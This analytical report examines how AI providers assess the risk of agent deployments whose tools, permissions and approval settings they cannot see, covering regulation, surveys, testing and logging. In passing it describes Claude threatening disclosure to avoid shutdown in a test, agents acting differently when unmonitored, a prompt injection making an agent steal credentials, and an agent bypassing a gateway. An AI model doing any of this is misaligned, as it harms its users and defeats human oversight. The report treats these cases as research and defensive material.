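Stein measured use by downloads, and could match download counts to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in the dataset. A download shows that somebody installed a server, but an agent may never have called its tools. The count also leaves out ready-made connectors in chat applications and may miss servers that tool operators host remotely. Stein suggests that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day.

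Software's share varies considerably depending on what is counted. Software-related tools made up 67% of the published tools in Stein's data and 90% of the downloads, while software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample. The categories aren't identical, but the spread is a reason not to treat any one of these figures as "the share of agents that write code".

Stein's data also cover only one part of a configuration. A public listing for a payment tool can't show whose bank account the tool will use or whether anyone has to approve the payment.

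Outside researchers have little chance to check providers' figures. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregated results. The arrangement lets outsiders ask different questions, but they can't learn about an approval step that never appeared in Anthropic's data.

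### What agent platforms leave to their customers

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues used public documentation to record 45 facts about each of 30 agents, including 13 enterprise platforms, as of the end of 2025. They didn't test the agents. They asked the companies for corrections, but only four replied with substantive comments.

For autonomy, they used the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role. The user is an operator who directs the work at level 1, a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. At level 4 the user only approves, and at level 5 the user only observes.

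On the enterprise platforms, autonomy was low while a customer was building an agent and high once the agent was running. During design, the customer chooses the triggers, actions and guardrails, sometimes with help from an AI assistant. Staufer and colleagues rate this stage at autonomy level 1 or 2, while the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. A new email or a database change can start the agent. On six of the platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and OpenAI's AgentKit, it can then complete the task without human involvement, so a customer who approved every part of the design may never see the individual actions.

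The platforms also leave much of the protection to the customer. Builders such as Zapier, Salesforce and AgentKit generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about any built-in ones. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe ways to set up guardrails but no sandboxing or other containment. For many, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

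Safety information was scarcest for this group. The Index has eight fields on safety and evaluation, or 104 entries for the 13 platforms, and the researchers found no public information for 69 of those entries (66%), compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. A safeguard or test may exist even where a field is empty, since a company may share such documents only with customers. But outsiders, including a model provider without a special arrangement, can't tell from public information whether it does.

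For example, customers of HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, create Breeze agents by filling in a template instead of writing code. The agents' actions need approval by default, but the customer can change that. Agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval, which takes them to level 5. Breeze agents act mainly on internal databases and company tools, which limits the harm they can do outside the company. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into the system but has published neither the methods nor the results.

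Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models, so at least three companies shape each agent. OpenAI trains the model, HubSpot writes the templates and the surrounding software, and the customer chooses the trigger and decides whether a person must approve. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot can't anticipate every use and that the customer can't inspect how the model behaves. OpenAI is further removed from the customer's choices than HubSpot is, and it couldn't tell from the "approval required" default in HubSpot's documentation how many customers have switched approval off.

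The Index rated the most capable version of each agent that a customer could readily set up, so a level 5 rating means that the platform permits full autonomy, not that most customers use it. The Index also excluded agents for a single field and agents that companies build for internal use. It would have left out the manufacturer's accounts-payable agent on both grounds.

### Do deployers know their own configurations?

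The deployer may not know which tools and accounts its agents can use either. The manufacturer's head of IT might correctly report that payments above 5,000 euros need approval, but not know that a pilot project from last spring still has a working key to the finance system.

Compare the Cloud's *Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Are Scoped Correctly. Two-Thirds Haven't Actually Checked* summarises a survey that suggests such gaps are common. The respondents included chief information officers, security chiefs and IT directors at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Among the findings:

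- 65% of organisations reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope.
- 34% check an agent's permissions at the moment it attempts an action. Most of the others review permissions periodically or set them once at the start.
- 14% let agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol without restriction. Of those that keep an approved list, fewer than half audit it regularly.
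- 31% of agent pilots had been paused or abandoned, many with credentials that still worked.

Abandoned pilot projects are especially hard for a model provider to track. When nobody runs an agent, it sends no requests and stops appearing in the provider's data, but its credential remains available to anyone who finds it.

However, these numbers may be unreliable. The article doesn't name the survey's sponsor or give the number of respondents. Its headline claim that two-thirds of organisations "haven't actually checked" also overstates the findings, because organisations that don't check permissions at the moment of action may still review them every quarter. The article also states that "of those" 65%, 29% suffered measurable harm and a further 36% caught a near miss. Since 29 and 36 add up to 65, both are probably shares of all the organisations surveyed. Taken literally, the article's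 wording would mean that 19% of all the organisations suffered harm, not 29%.

Managers can also answer some of the questions more reliably than others. An IT director could plausibly know whether the company restricts outside connections. It is harder to know whether an agent has acted "outside its intended scope", because that depends on how precisely anyone defined the scope and whether anyone noticed the agent exceeding it. A careless company with poor logs may therefore report fewer incidents than a careful one.

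Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, cite a finding by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, that 68% of surveyed organisations can't clearly tell the activity of people from that of AI agents. They don't describe the sample or name the survey's sponsor. The problem is real, though. For example, if the manufacturer's agent used an accountant's login instead of its own service account, the finance system would record the actions of both under the accountant's name. It is unclear how common this is.

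Stein cites a more informative survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use. It found that 68% of deployers restrict their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. But an agent can do damage within ten steps. The manufacturer's agent needs only three to pay an invoice, so the limit would never stop it.

Companies that sell AI products or advice also have a stake in the results of their surveys. Security vendors benefit from alarming results, and consultancies from signs that everyone else is already adopting agents. Staufer and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents, but caution that such estimates and reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. Readers of the McKinsey survey do know who conducted it and how many companies responded. A survey without those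 details can make it plausible that many deployers have lost track of their agents' access, but its percentages are too unreliable to use in a risk estimate.

Even a well-run survey records only what managers believe. To check their answers, someone would have to list the credentials that still work and look up each one's permissions in the connected systems.

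## How providers assess risk for configurations they cannot see

A model provider has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release before any customer has connected it to tools or accounts. After release, the provider has to keep that judgement up to date, although it can't look up the permissions of most customers' agents. Providers compensate with demanding tests, contract terms and limits on who gets access.

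### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable such models. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use, including use by deployers.

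A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale from the model to those who build on it and use it. A weakness that lets the same forged invoice deceive agents at thousands of companies might meet that definition, since all of them would have inherited it from one model, but one manufacturer losing 40,000 euros to a forger does not. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can also determine whether it is designated as a model with systemic risk in the first place.

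These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros. On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

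The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out the corresponding duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, who are often not the companies that trained the model. For example, a company that sells an agent for screening job applicants would have to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, and evaluate further risks found through post-market monitoring under Article 72. Any remaining risks must be acceptable. These rules start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

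Article 9 allows the seller to work from assumptions. When it chooses safeguards, it must consider the expertise it can expect of the deployer and the "presumable context" of use. The duty also covers only risks that the seller can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves out harms from real-world interactions that the system provider didn't foresee. Excessive access would still be a risk that the seller can reduce by design, because although it can't control which account a customer connects, it could design the agent to refuse an account with more permissions than the job needs.

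Three US states regulate large developers of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, and New York's will do the same from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Gardhouse and colleagues note that the California and New York laws assign duties by developer size instead of classifying each model or system. This approach avoids arguments about what an agent is for, but it may miss capable agents from smaller companies.

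### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, includes access to tools and the level of human oversight among the possible sources of systemic risk, so signatories have accepted that configurations can affect that risk. Following the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance with the Act but isn't conclusive evidence of it.

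Under Measure 3.2, signatories test what the model can do, what it tends to do, what its surroundings allow it to do, or what effects it has. Appendix 3.2 requires these tests to match the model's expected use, for example by giving it equivalent tools. Expected use includes integrations planned or under consideration for the model. It also includes integrations already in use with similar models, but only "if such integrations are known to the Signatory" and the signatory can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

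That condition is reasonable, since nobody can reproduce a set-up they have never heard of, but it also means that a provider that knows less about its customers has less to test. The manufacturer's provider can learn from API requests that customers connect payment tools, so it should test the model with one, but the requests don't show whether the accounts behind those tools usually have a spending limit. Measure 3.1 partly makes up for this by having signatories gather information that isn't tied to one model, through market analyses, interviews and surveys, for example. A provider could ask deployers about their approval limits, although the answers would, as usual, record only what managers believe.

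Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring after release. A signatory that provides or deploys systems containing its own model must monitor the model in those systems, so Anthropic must do this for Claude Code. For other systems, Samwald and colleagues give examples of methods that signatories must consider, though they don't have to adopt every one. These include user feedback, incident forms, watching public forums, privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, and collecting information about breaches of use restrictions. The firmest requirement therefore covers the products where the provider already sees the most. A provider could use several of the other methods and still not find out what the manufacturer's service account is allowed to do.

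Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. This access helps evaluators examine the model, but it does not show them customers' accounts.

**The safety margin.** Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, signatories decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept. They define tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, then apply a safety margin that has to allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. These uncertainties include the possibility that someone will deactivate a safeguard, as a deployer does by switching off approvals. The Code gives no figure for the margin, so each provider chooses its own. A provider that knows little about approval settings ought to choose a wider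 one.

Martino Lena objects that providers make many such choices, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, who agree to justify their acceptance criteria and to keep track of key decisions in case the AI Office asks. But the AI Office still has to judge a provider's margin without a common standard.

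Measure 5.1's examples of mitigations include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, limiting API access to vetted users and offering tools that help others reduce the risk. Such tools are useful when the provider can't see a configuration. The provider can't set the manufacturer's 5,000-euro limit, but it can supply an approval feature that makes such a limit easy to build. Filters and refusals are less effective in this situation. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that they work best when misuse is a single harmful request, and much less well when harm builds up over a long sequence of actions.

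**Stated assumptions.** Before release, signatories send the AI Office a Model Report. It must explain the uncertainties and assumptions about how customers will use the model and integrate it into AI systems (Measure 7.3), and describe the foreseeable conditions in which the case for release would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). These statements are more useful when they are worded so that later evidence could contradict them, as in "No more than 1% of payment tasks run without approval", than when they are worded like "Customers will apply appropriate oversight", which nobody can check.

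Measure 7.6 calls for an updated report within a reasonable time after the provider becomes aware of a material change in the model's integrations. A provider that doesn't measure how customers configure their agents may never learn of such a change. In most cases, the provider must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models, but an update can repeat an old assumption if no new data contradict it. The public may not see the assumption, since signatories publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

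### Testing a demanding configuration

If a provider doesn't know how much access customers give their agents, it can test the model with a great deal of access. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. Claude had a broad goal, such as promoting US industrial competitiveness, and access to a simulated company's internal emails. It learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan.

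Tests like this can expose behaviour before any customer runs into it. Providers report many such results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Gardhouse and colleagues cite Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to support the claim that advanced agents enable people with less technical skill to carry out cyberattacks. Such a finding matters even if most deployers are careful, because an attacker will choose the configuration that works best.

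Demanding tests are less reliable for accidents and manipulation, where the outcome depends on circumstances that the tester has to imagine. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its own offices. The first trial lost money, but results improved substantially months later with better models and oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive. The same system then ran a vending machine at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, but there it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues think the researchers could not have anticipated the ways these new customers found to derail the agent.

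### Forbidding or restricting uses by contract

A provider can also prohibit some configurations. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 requires review by a qualified professional when Claude is used for advice or decisions that affect individuals in fields such as law, health care and finance. But the rule applies to consumer-facing uses, not dealings between businesses, so it wouldn't require anyone to check the manufacturer's payments to its suppliers.

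Contract terms work best for the parts of a configuration that the provider can already see. On a plain API, for example, a provider could enforce a ban on payment tools fairly well, because the tools appear in the requests. A rule that a person must approve every payment would be very hard to enforce, because the requests may not show the approval.

Regulators may not give such terms much weight either. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission would treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. These systems include agent platforms that customers can adapt to many jobs. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the other materials showed high-risk uses to be feasible and foreseeable.

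A provider's ban on high-risk uses can leave customers less informed. Under the EU AI Act, a customer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must help with documentation, known limitations and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system in this way. A customer who ignores the ban would therefore have the duties without a right to the information needed to fulfil them. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, says there is "a degree of legal fiction" in the idea that a user can step into the provider's role, since many of the duties presuppose knowledge or control that the user may not have.

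Contracts could be more useful if they required customers to disclose information as well as restricting use. Samwald and colleagues mention agreements with downstream companies to share information relevant to systemic risk. A provider might require customers with payment tools to declare their approval limits and report changes. Some declarations would be wrong or out of date, but the provider would have a figure to put in its risk assessment, and a false declaration would be a breach of contract.

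### Limiting access to vetted customers

A provider can check who the customer is before granting access to the riskiest capabilities. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. People and companies doing defensive security work can verify their identity through it to get fuller use of the cybersecurity capabilities of OpenAI's models.

Vetting is mainly a defence against hostile customers. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers, probably a Chinese state-sponsored group, reportedly used agents based on Claude. An identity check might have stopped them or at least made access harder to get.

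Vetting customers does little about an honest customer with a dangerous set-up. In another case that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal its user's credentials and code. The user of a hijacked agent may be someone who would pass an identity check. The manufacturer would pass one too, and could switch from a test account to a live one the next day. If the customer is an agent platform, the provider may have vetted one company and admitted thousands of deployers it knows nothing about.

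When a provider vets a customer, it could also vet the configuration, for instance by asking to see the permissions of the agent's accounts. This is feasible for a few dozen customers with access to an unusually dangerous capability, but it seems much harder to do for every company that uses an agent for routine work such as paying invoices.

### How a change in configurations changes the average risk

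An invented calculation shows how much can depend on information that the provider lacks. Suppose that customers use a model in only two configurations. In the first, a person checks every payment, and one task in a million causes harm. In the second, nobody checks, and one task in a thousand does. If *s* is the share of tasks in the second configuration, the average risk per task is:

(1 − *s*) × 0.000001 + *s* × 0.001

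The table gives the expected number of harmful tasks per million when that share rises from 1% to 20%.

| Source of harm | 1% of tasks unchecked | 20% of tasks unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Checked tasks | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Unchecked tasks | 10 | 200 |
| Total | 10.99 | 200.8 |

The average risk rises about 18-fold, although the model is the same and the provider would get the same results if it repeated its original tests of both configurations. If customers also gave the model ten times as many tasks, the number of harmful tasks would rise more than 180-fold.

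Even at the starting share of 1%, unchecked tasks cause 91% of the harm. The average therefore depends almost entirely on how common the unchecked configuration is. If the provider knows only that its share is between 1% and 20%, the estimate of the average is uncertain by a factor of 18, even if both rates have been measured precisely. The provider would need to know the share of tasks that use this configuration, not the share of customers.

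A safety margin helps only if the actual share is not too far above the assumed one. If the provider assumed a share of 1% and decided that it could tolerate ten times the resulting risk, the margin would run out when the share reached about 11%.

Real configurations vary far more than this, and harms differ in size, so the figure of 18 is only an illustration. But a large shift in how people supervise agents is plausible. In Claude Code, experienced users choose full automatic approval about twice as often as new users.

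### Does worst-case testing make deployment data unnecessary?

A provider might reply that it can just test the riskiest configuration. If at most one task in a thousand causes harm there, the average rate of harm across all configurations can't be higher, whichever ones customers use. The provider could then avoid inspecting customers' configurations, which would spare them some intrusive monitoring.

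Tiers based on a model's capabilities make good sense for some risks, including when providers can't see how deployers have set up their agents. If a model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon even with the best tools and no safeguards, the deployer's setup hardly matters for that risk.

However, the argument depends on the model doing well in the worst case. In the invented example, the worst-case test gives an upper limit of 1,000 harmful tasks per million. The true average is about 11 per million when 1% of tasks go unchecked and about 200 per million when 20% do. If the provider would accept 50 per million, the first situation is acceptable and the second is not, but the worst-case test gives the same result for both.

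An agent that can make payments without an approval step will sometimes be tricked by prompt injection into paying a fraudster. A provider that cannot see whether deployers have such controls can refuse to let anyone build payment agents, but this would penalise deployers with good controls. Or it can rely on deployers' controls, in which case it needs some evidence that they exist.

The worst configuration is also hard to identify, because removing a tool can increase risk. If the manufacturer removed `lookup_supplier`, its agent could no longer compare the bank account on an invoice with the one on record. A test with every tool switched on might miss that weakness. Providers can't test every combination either. The 177,436 public tools that Stein collected could form about 15.7 billion pairs, even without counting differences in accounts or approval rules. Most pairs are harmless or pointless,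 but a provider has to know which tools customers actually combine to pick the pairs worth testing.

Finally, a model may behave better during testing than in deployment. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect to be monitored and act differently when they don't. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to minimise the risk of such deception during evaluations, but they can't be sure they have eliminated it, and if it occurs, the supposed upper limit is too low.

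Worst-case tests can therefore replace deployment data when the model passes them convincingly and the tester has good reason to think the case is the worst. Neither condition is likely to hold for an agent that handles payments, so the provider still needs some deployment data, though not in much detail. With a limit of 50 harmful tasks per million, the provider in the example would need to know whether unchecked tasks make up more than about 5% of the total, but wouldn't have to inspect any customer's accounts.

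## Logs and telemetry that could show how an agent is configured

A model provider can't tell from its own traffic what share of payment tasks run without a person's approval, but other companies' systems could record it. The manufacturer's agent software holds large payments until somebody approves them, so it can log each decision. The finance system can log which account made each payment. If the provider received those records, it could replace some assumptions in its risk assessment with data.

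### One payment in a log

Suppose the agent processes a genuine invoice for 6,800 euros, which is above the manufacturer's limit and therefore needs approval. A full log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who creates it | Who stores it | Does the provider receive it on a plain API? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session number | `88213` | Agent software | Manufacturer | Only if the software adds it to its requests |
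| Agent identity | `accounts-payable-1` | Manufacturer's IT department | Manufacturer | Only if the software adds it |
| Tool call | `create_payment`, 6,800 euros, invoice 7804 | Model | Manufacturer, and the provider if the contract allows | Yes |
| Permission used | "Create payments", through the service account | Finance system | Finance system's operator | No |
| Approval | Employee 417 approved at 14:32 | Agent software, when the employee clicks | Manufacturer | No |
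| Result | Payment 90313 sent to the bank | Finance system | Finance system's operator, and the manufacturer if it keeps the reply | Only what the software passes back to the model |
| Configuration version | 14 | Manufacturer's developers | Manufacturer | No |

The permission field shows which permissions the agent used, which may be far fewer than it has. If the service account can also change suppliers' bank details but the agent has never done so, no log entry will show that permission. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, counts a log as covering permissions only if it records the permissions or limits that determine whether an action is allowed, not just the agent's name.

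The configuration version could fill that gap if the manufacturer keeps a record of version 14's tools, account permissions and approval limit, and if every change produces a new version number. If the credential is stored separately, an employee could replace a test key with a live one and the log would still show version 14.

Checking a rule against a log has three possible outcomes, according to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026): the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the log can't settle the question. Without the approval field, the manufacturer could never check its 5,000-euro rule, however many payments it logged. *Auditable Agents* also argues that logs should include failed attempts. In its example, an agent sends an email with a person's approval, but the log omits an earlier version that a policy check had blocked. An auditor then can't tell whether the email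 was ordinary or an attempt to get around the check.

Some real logs have no field for approvals. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed 253,391 tool calls by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, comparing the time from call to result with the time the tool itself ran. The difference could include time spent waiting for approval, starting a program or passing back its output. It was 0.13 seconds for the median call and 10 seconds or more for the 1% of calls where it was longest. The researchers suspected that approvals explained the long delays among shell commands, but could not confirm it, even though they had far more detailed timings than a provider gets on a plain API.

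### The 2024 proposal for visibility into agents

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, brought together three measures that would show where, why, how and by whom agents are used:

- **Agent identifiers** would tell a bank or website that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. An identifier could come with an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools, permissions and goals, its developers and its user.
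- **Real-time monitoring** would check actions as they happen and could, for example, pause a large transaction until the user confirms it. It doesn't require anyone to store the activity.
- **Activity logs** would record selected inputs and outputs, so that investigators could later trace what caused a harm.

They presented these as options that needed more research and suggested collecting more information where the risk is higher.

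Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for any company that runs an AI system and serves it to users, including one that offers a model through an API. They reason that such a company already sees the system's inputs and outputs, so it can attach identifiers, monitor and keep logs. This reasoning holds for a model's outputs, but not for the manufacturer's approval step or service account. Chan and colleagues partly address this gap by asking tool operators to keep logs too, since those logs may show more about a tool's effects.

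Logging has advanced the most since 2024. A shared format for agent telemetry now exists, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the full chain of an agent's actions. Some providers already monitored traffic automatically when Chan and colleagues wrote, and some still do, as with Anthropic's safety systems on Microsoft Foundry. Identifiers are less advanced. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes their use as not yet standardised or mature.

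### Logs that the deployer keeps

The manufacturer can itself record almost every field in the table, because it wrote the agent software and can export records from the finance system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging the task, the permissions in force, the tool's inputs and outputs, and whether someone approved the action. It also recommends recording links that show which earlier information led to each action, though these take the most resources to record and search. For the forged invoice, such a link would connect the new bank account in the payment to the document that contained it.

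Joining separate logs can take work even inside one company. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a working system in which five agents each write their own log, so following one request means combining the logs of all the agents it reached. Participants in NIST's workshops also said that logging across distributed systems is difficult.

A log kept by the agent software contains only what its developers chose to record. Operating-system tracing can record more, such as a program that the agent started without using a named tool. *AgentLoupe* (2026) measured the slowdown from tracing by running Claude Code on three tasks. Its own tracing tool added between 4.5% and 8.0% to the completion time, and an existing tool, AgentSight, added between 1.7% and 4.5%. These figures are rough because they come from only three tasks, but they suggest that speed is not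 a major obstacle. Such tracing would still miss the five o'clock check in the finance system, because that check happens on another company's computers.

**Protection against changes.** If an attacker takes over an agent, the attacker may also be able to edit its log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

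| Level | How it works | What it prevents or reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone with access can edit the file | Nothing |
| 1 | The system only allows new entries at the end | Deleting or reordering entries |
| 2 | Each entry contains a fingerprint calculated from the one before | Editing an old entry, because the later fingerprints no longer match |
| 3 | The system also signs entries digitally | Lets an outsider check them without trusting the system that holds the log |

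Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection of the kind in the last two rows. Even a signed log can contain a false entry. If the agent software records "approved" whenever a payment goes through, the signature proves only that nobody changed the word afterwards. The manufacturer could also rebuild a chain of fingerprints after an embarrassing payment, unless it had already given someone else a recent fingerprint.

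### Tool gateways

A tool gateway is a program between the agent and its tools. If every call passes through it, one program can record most of the fields that the manufacturer would otherwise collect from several places. For the payment of 6,800 euros, it would work like this:

1. The agent software sends the model's call to the gateway instead of the finance system.
2. The gateway compares the call with the manufacturer's rules and finds that it needs approval.
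3. An employee approves it, and the gateway records who did so and when.
4. The gateway adds the credential and forwards the call.
5. It records the finance system's reply and returns it to the agent software.

The company can trace an agent without its source code. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) traced Codex, Claude Code and other third-party agents by placing intermediaries in front of their models and tools and by intercepting actions in their sandboxes.

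A gateway can also enforce rules that depend on earlier actions. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many violations consist of a sequence of steps, such as reading a customer database and then emailing the data out. They propose a check outside the agent that considers which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it wants to do next and the state of the wider organisation. The manufacturer could use such a check to stop the ten forged invoices of 4,900 euros, by limiting the total that its agents may pay to new bank accounts in a day. The paper provides a framework but no experimental results, and at least two of its authors are affiliated with a company, Kyvvu.

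Checking actions before they run and writing tamper-evident records can add little delay. Nian and colleagues found a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which the manufacturer would hardly notice on a payment that may wait an hour for approval. Keeping the gateway running reliably is probably a larger burden than the delay, since the agent can't pay anyone when the gateway is down. The gateway may also be an attractive target because it may hold credentials for many systems.

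A gateway records only the calls that go through it. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending email and so avoids the controlled email tool. An agent with a second credential could likewise make payments without going through the gateway. The manufacturer can prevent this by having the finance system accept calls only from the gateway. The manufacturer would also have to route any provider-hosted connector through the gateway.

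The gateway's record also ends at the finance system's reply, which may be no more than "accepted".

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Telemetry is a record of a system's operation that the system automatically sends to whoever monitors it. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for such records, and many companies use it for ordinary software. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a working group began extending it to generative AI in April 2024, starting with calls to models and later adding agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol.

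The standard represents a session as a trace made up of timed steps, called spans. A trace of the manufacturer's agent might look like this:

```text
invoke_agent accounts-payable
    chat
    execute_tool read_invoice
    chat
    execute_tool lookup_supplier
    chat
    execute_tool create_payment
```

Each `chat` is a call to the model. Anyone who reads the trace can tell which tools the agent used, in what order, and how long each took.

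OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists fields for a tool's name, type and description, the call's identifier, and errors. The fields for the tool's inputs and result are optional because they may contain sensitive data, so the payment's amount and bank account appear only if the manufacturer turns those fields on. The list has no field for the permission used or for a person's approval. The manufacturer could add its own, but another company's software wouldn't be able to interpret them.

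The conventions cover configuration only slightly better. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier, the agent's version and the conversation. It also has a field for the full list of tools, but advises against filling it in by default because the list can be long. A default trace therefore omits any tool that the agent had but didn't use. If somebody gave the accounts-payable agent an email tool last week, the tool wouldn't appear in a default trace until the agent sent an email.

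Companies can join their records if they cooperate. Greptime explains that an agent and an MCP server used to produce two unconnected traces. The newer conventions let the agent's side send the server a shared identifier, so the server's record of a call appears under the agent's record of that call. If the manufacturer and the finance system's operator both supported this, the manufacturer could match its approval to the operator's record of the payment without comparing times and amounts.

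*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) found that tracing added only 0.1% to the time an agent took to complete a request. Traces averaged 4.6 megabytes per request, and the largest was 27 megabytes. At the average size, traces for 500 invoices a month would take up 2.3 gigabytes, which costs very little to store, and short invoice sessions would probably need less. A company with millions of sessions would have more reason to keep only a sample, which might leave out a payment that an investigator needs to examine.

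The largest gaps probably come from tools that nobody has set up to produce records. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to manually add records of tool calls that automatic software misses, and the manufacturer wrote all three of its tools itself. The format is also unfinished. OpenTelemetry has moved the conventions to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, says they still have "Development" status there, so names and fields may change. A provider that collected these records from many customers would have to handle several versions at once.

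### Session and agent identifiers sent with requests

The manufacturer could include the first two fields of its log, a session number and an agent identity, in every request to the provider. The provider could then reliably group requests into sessions, as OpenAI already can when developers use its chained responses.

A stable identifier for each agent would also let the provider count every deployment once, and an agent platform could use separate identifiers for its customers without naming them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends identifiers for individual running agents, not just types of agent, so that investigators can tell which of several identical copies took an action.

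Identifiers would be even more useful if they included the configuration version. The provider would see that the manufacturer had moved from version 14 to version 15 on Tuesday and could ask what had changed, although it wouldn't know what either version contains.

Identifiers are very easy to transmit, but someone has to assign them consistently. A developer might reuse one number for every session or give each request a new one, and either mistake would make the provider's groupings wrong. A customer who wants to hide a pattern can do the same on purpose. A plain identifier also doesn't prove who sent it, since any program with the manufacturer's API key could use the name `accounts-payable-1`. Random identifiers give some privacy, but Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could still help an outsider identify the user.

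Even perfect identifiers leave out permissions and approvals.

### Summary reports to the provider

A provider assessing average risk doesn't need the log of every payment. The manufacturer could count the entries in its own log and send only the totals, for example once a quarter:

| Item | Accounts-payable agent, third quarter |
|---|---|
| Payments created | 1,260 |
| Payments that a person approved individually | 170 |
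| Payments without individual approval | 1,090 |
| Highest amount payable without approval | 5,000 euros |
| Can the account change suppliers' bank details? | No |
| Configuration changes | 2 |

This report contains no invoices, supplier names or bank details, but it covers the permissions and approvals that API requests omit. Chan and colleagues discuss aggregated records as the least intrusive form of access and mention differential privacy, which adds small random errors to totals so that nobody can infer much about any single record.

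The manufacturer and the provider would first have to agree on definitions. An employee who releases a batch of 60 payments with one click may not have read any of them. Without a common definition, one company would report this as 60 approvals and another as none, and the provider's average would mix the two.

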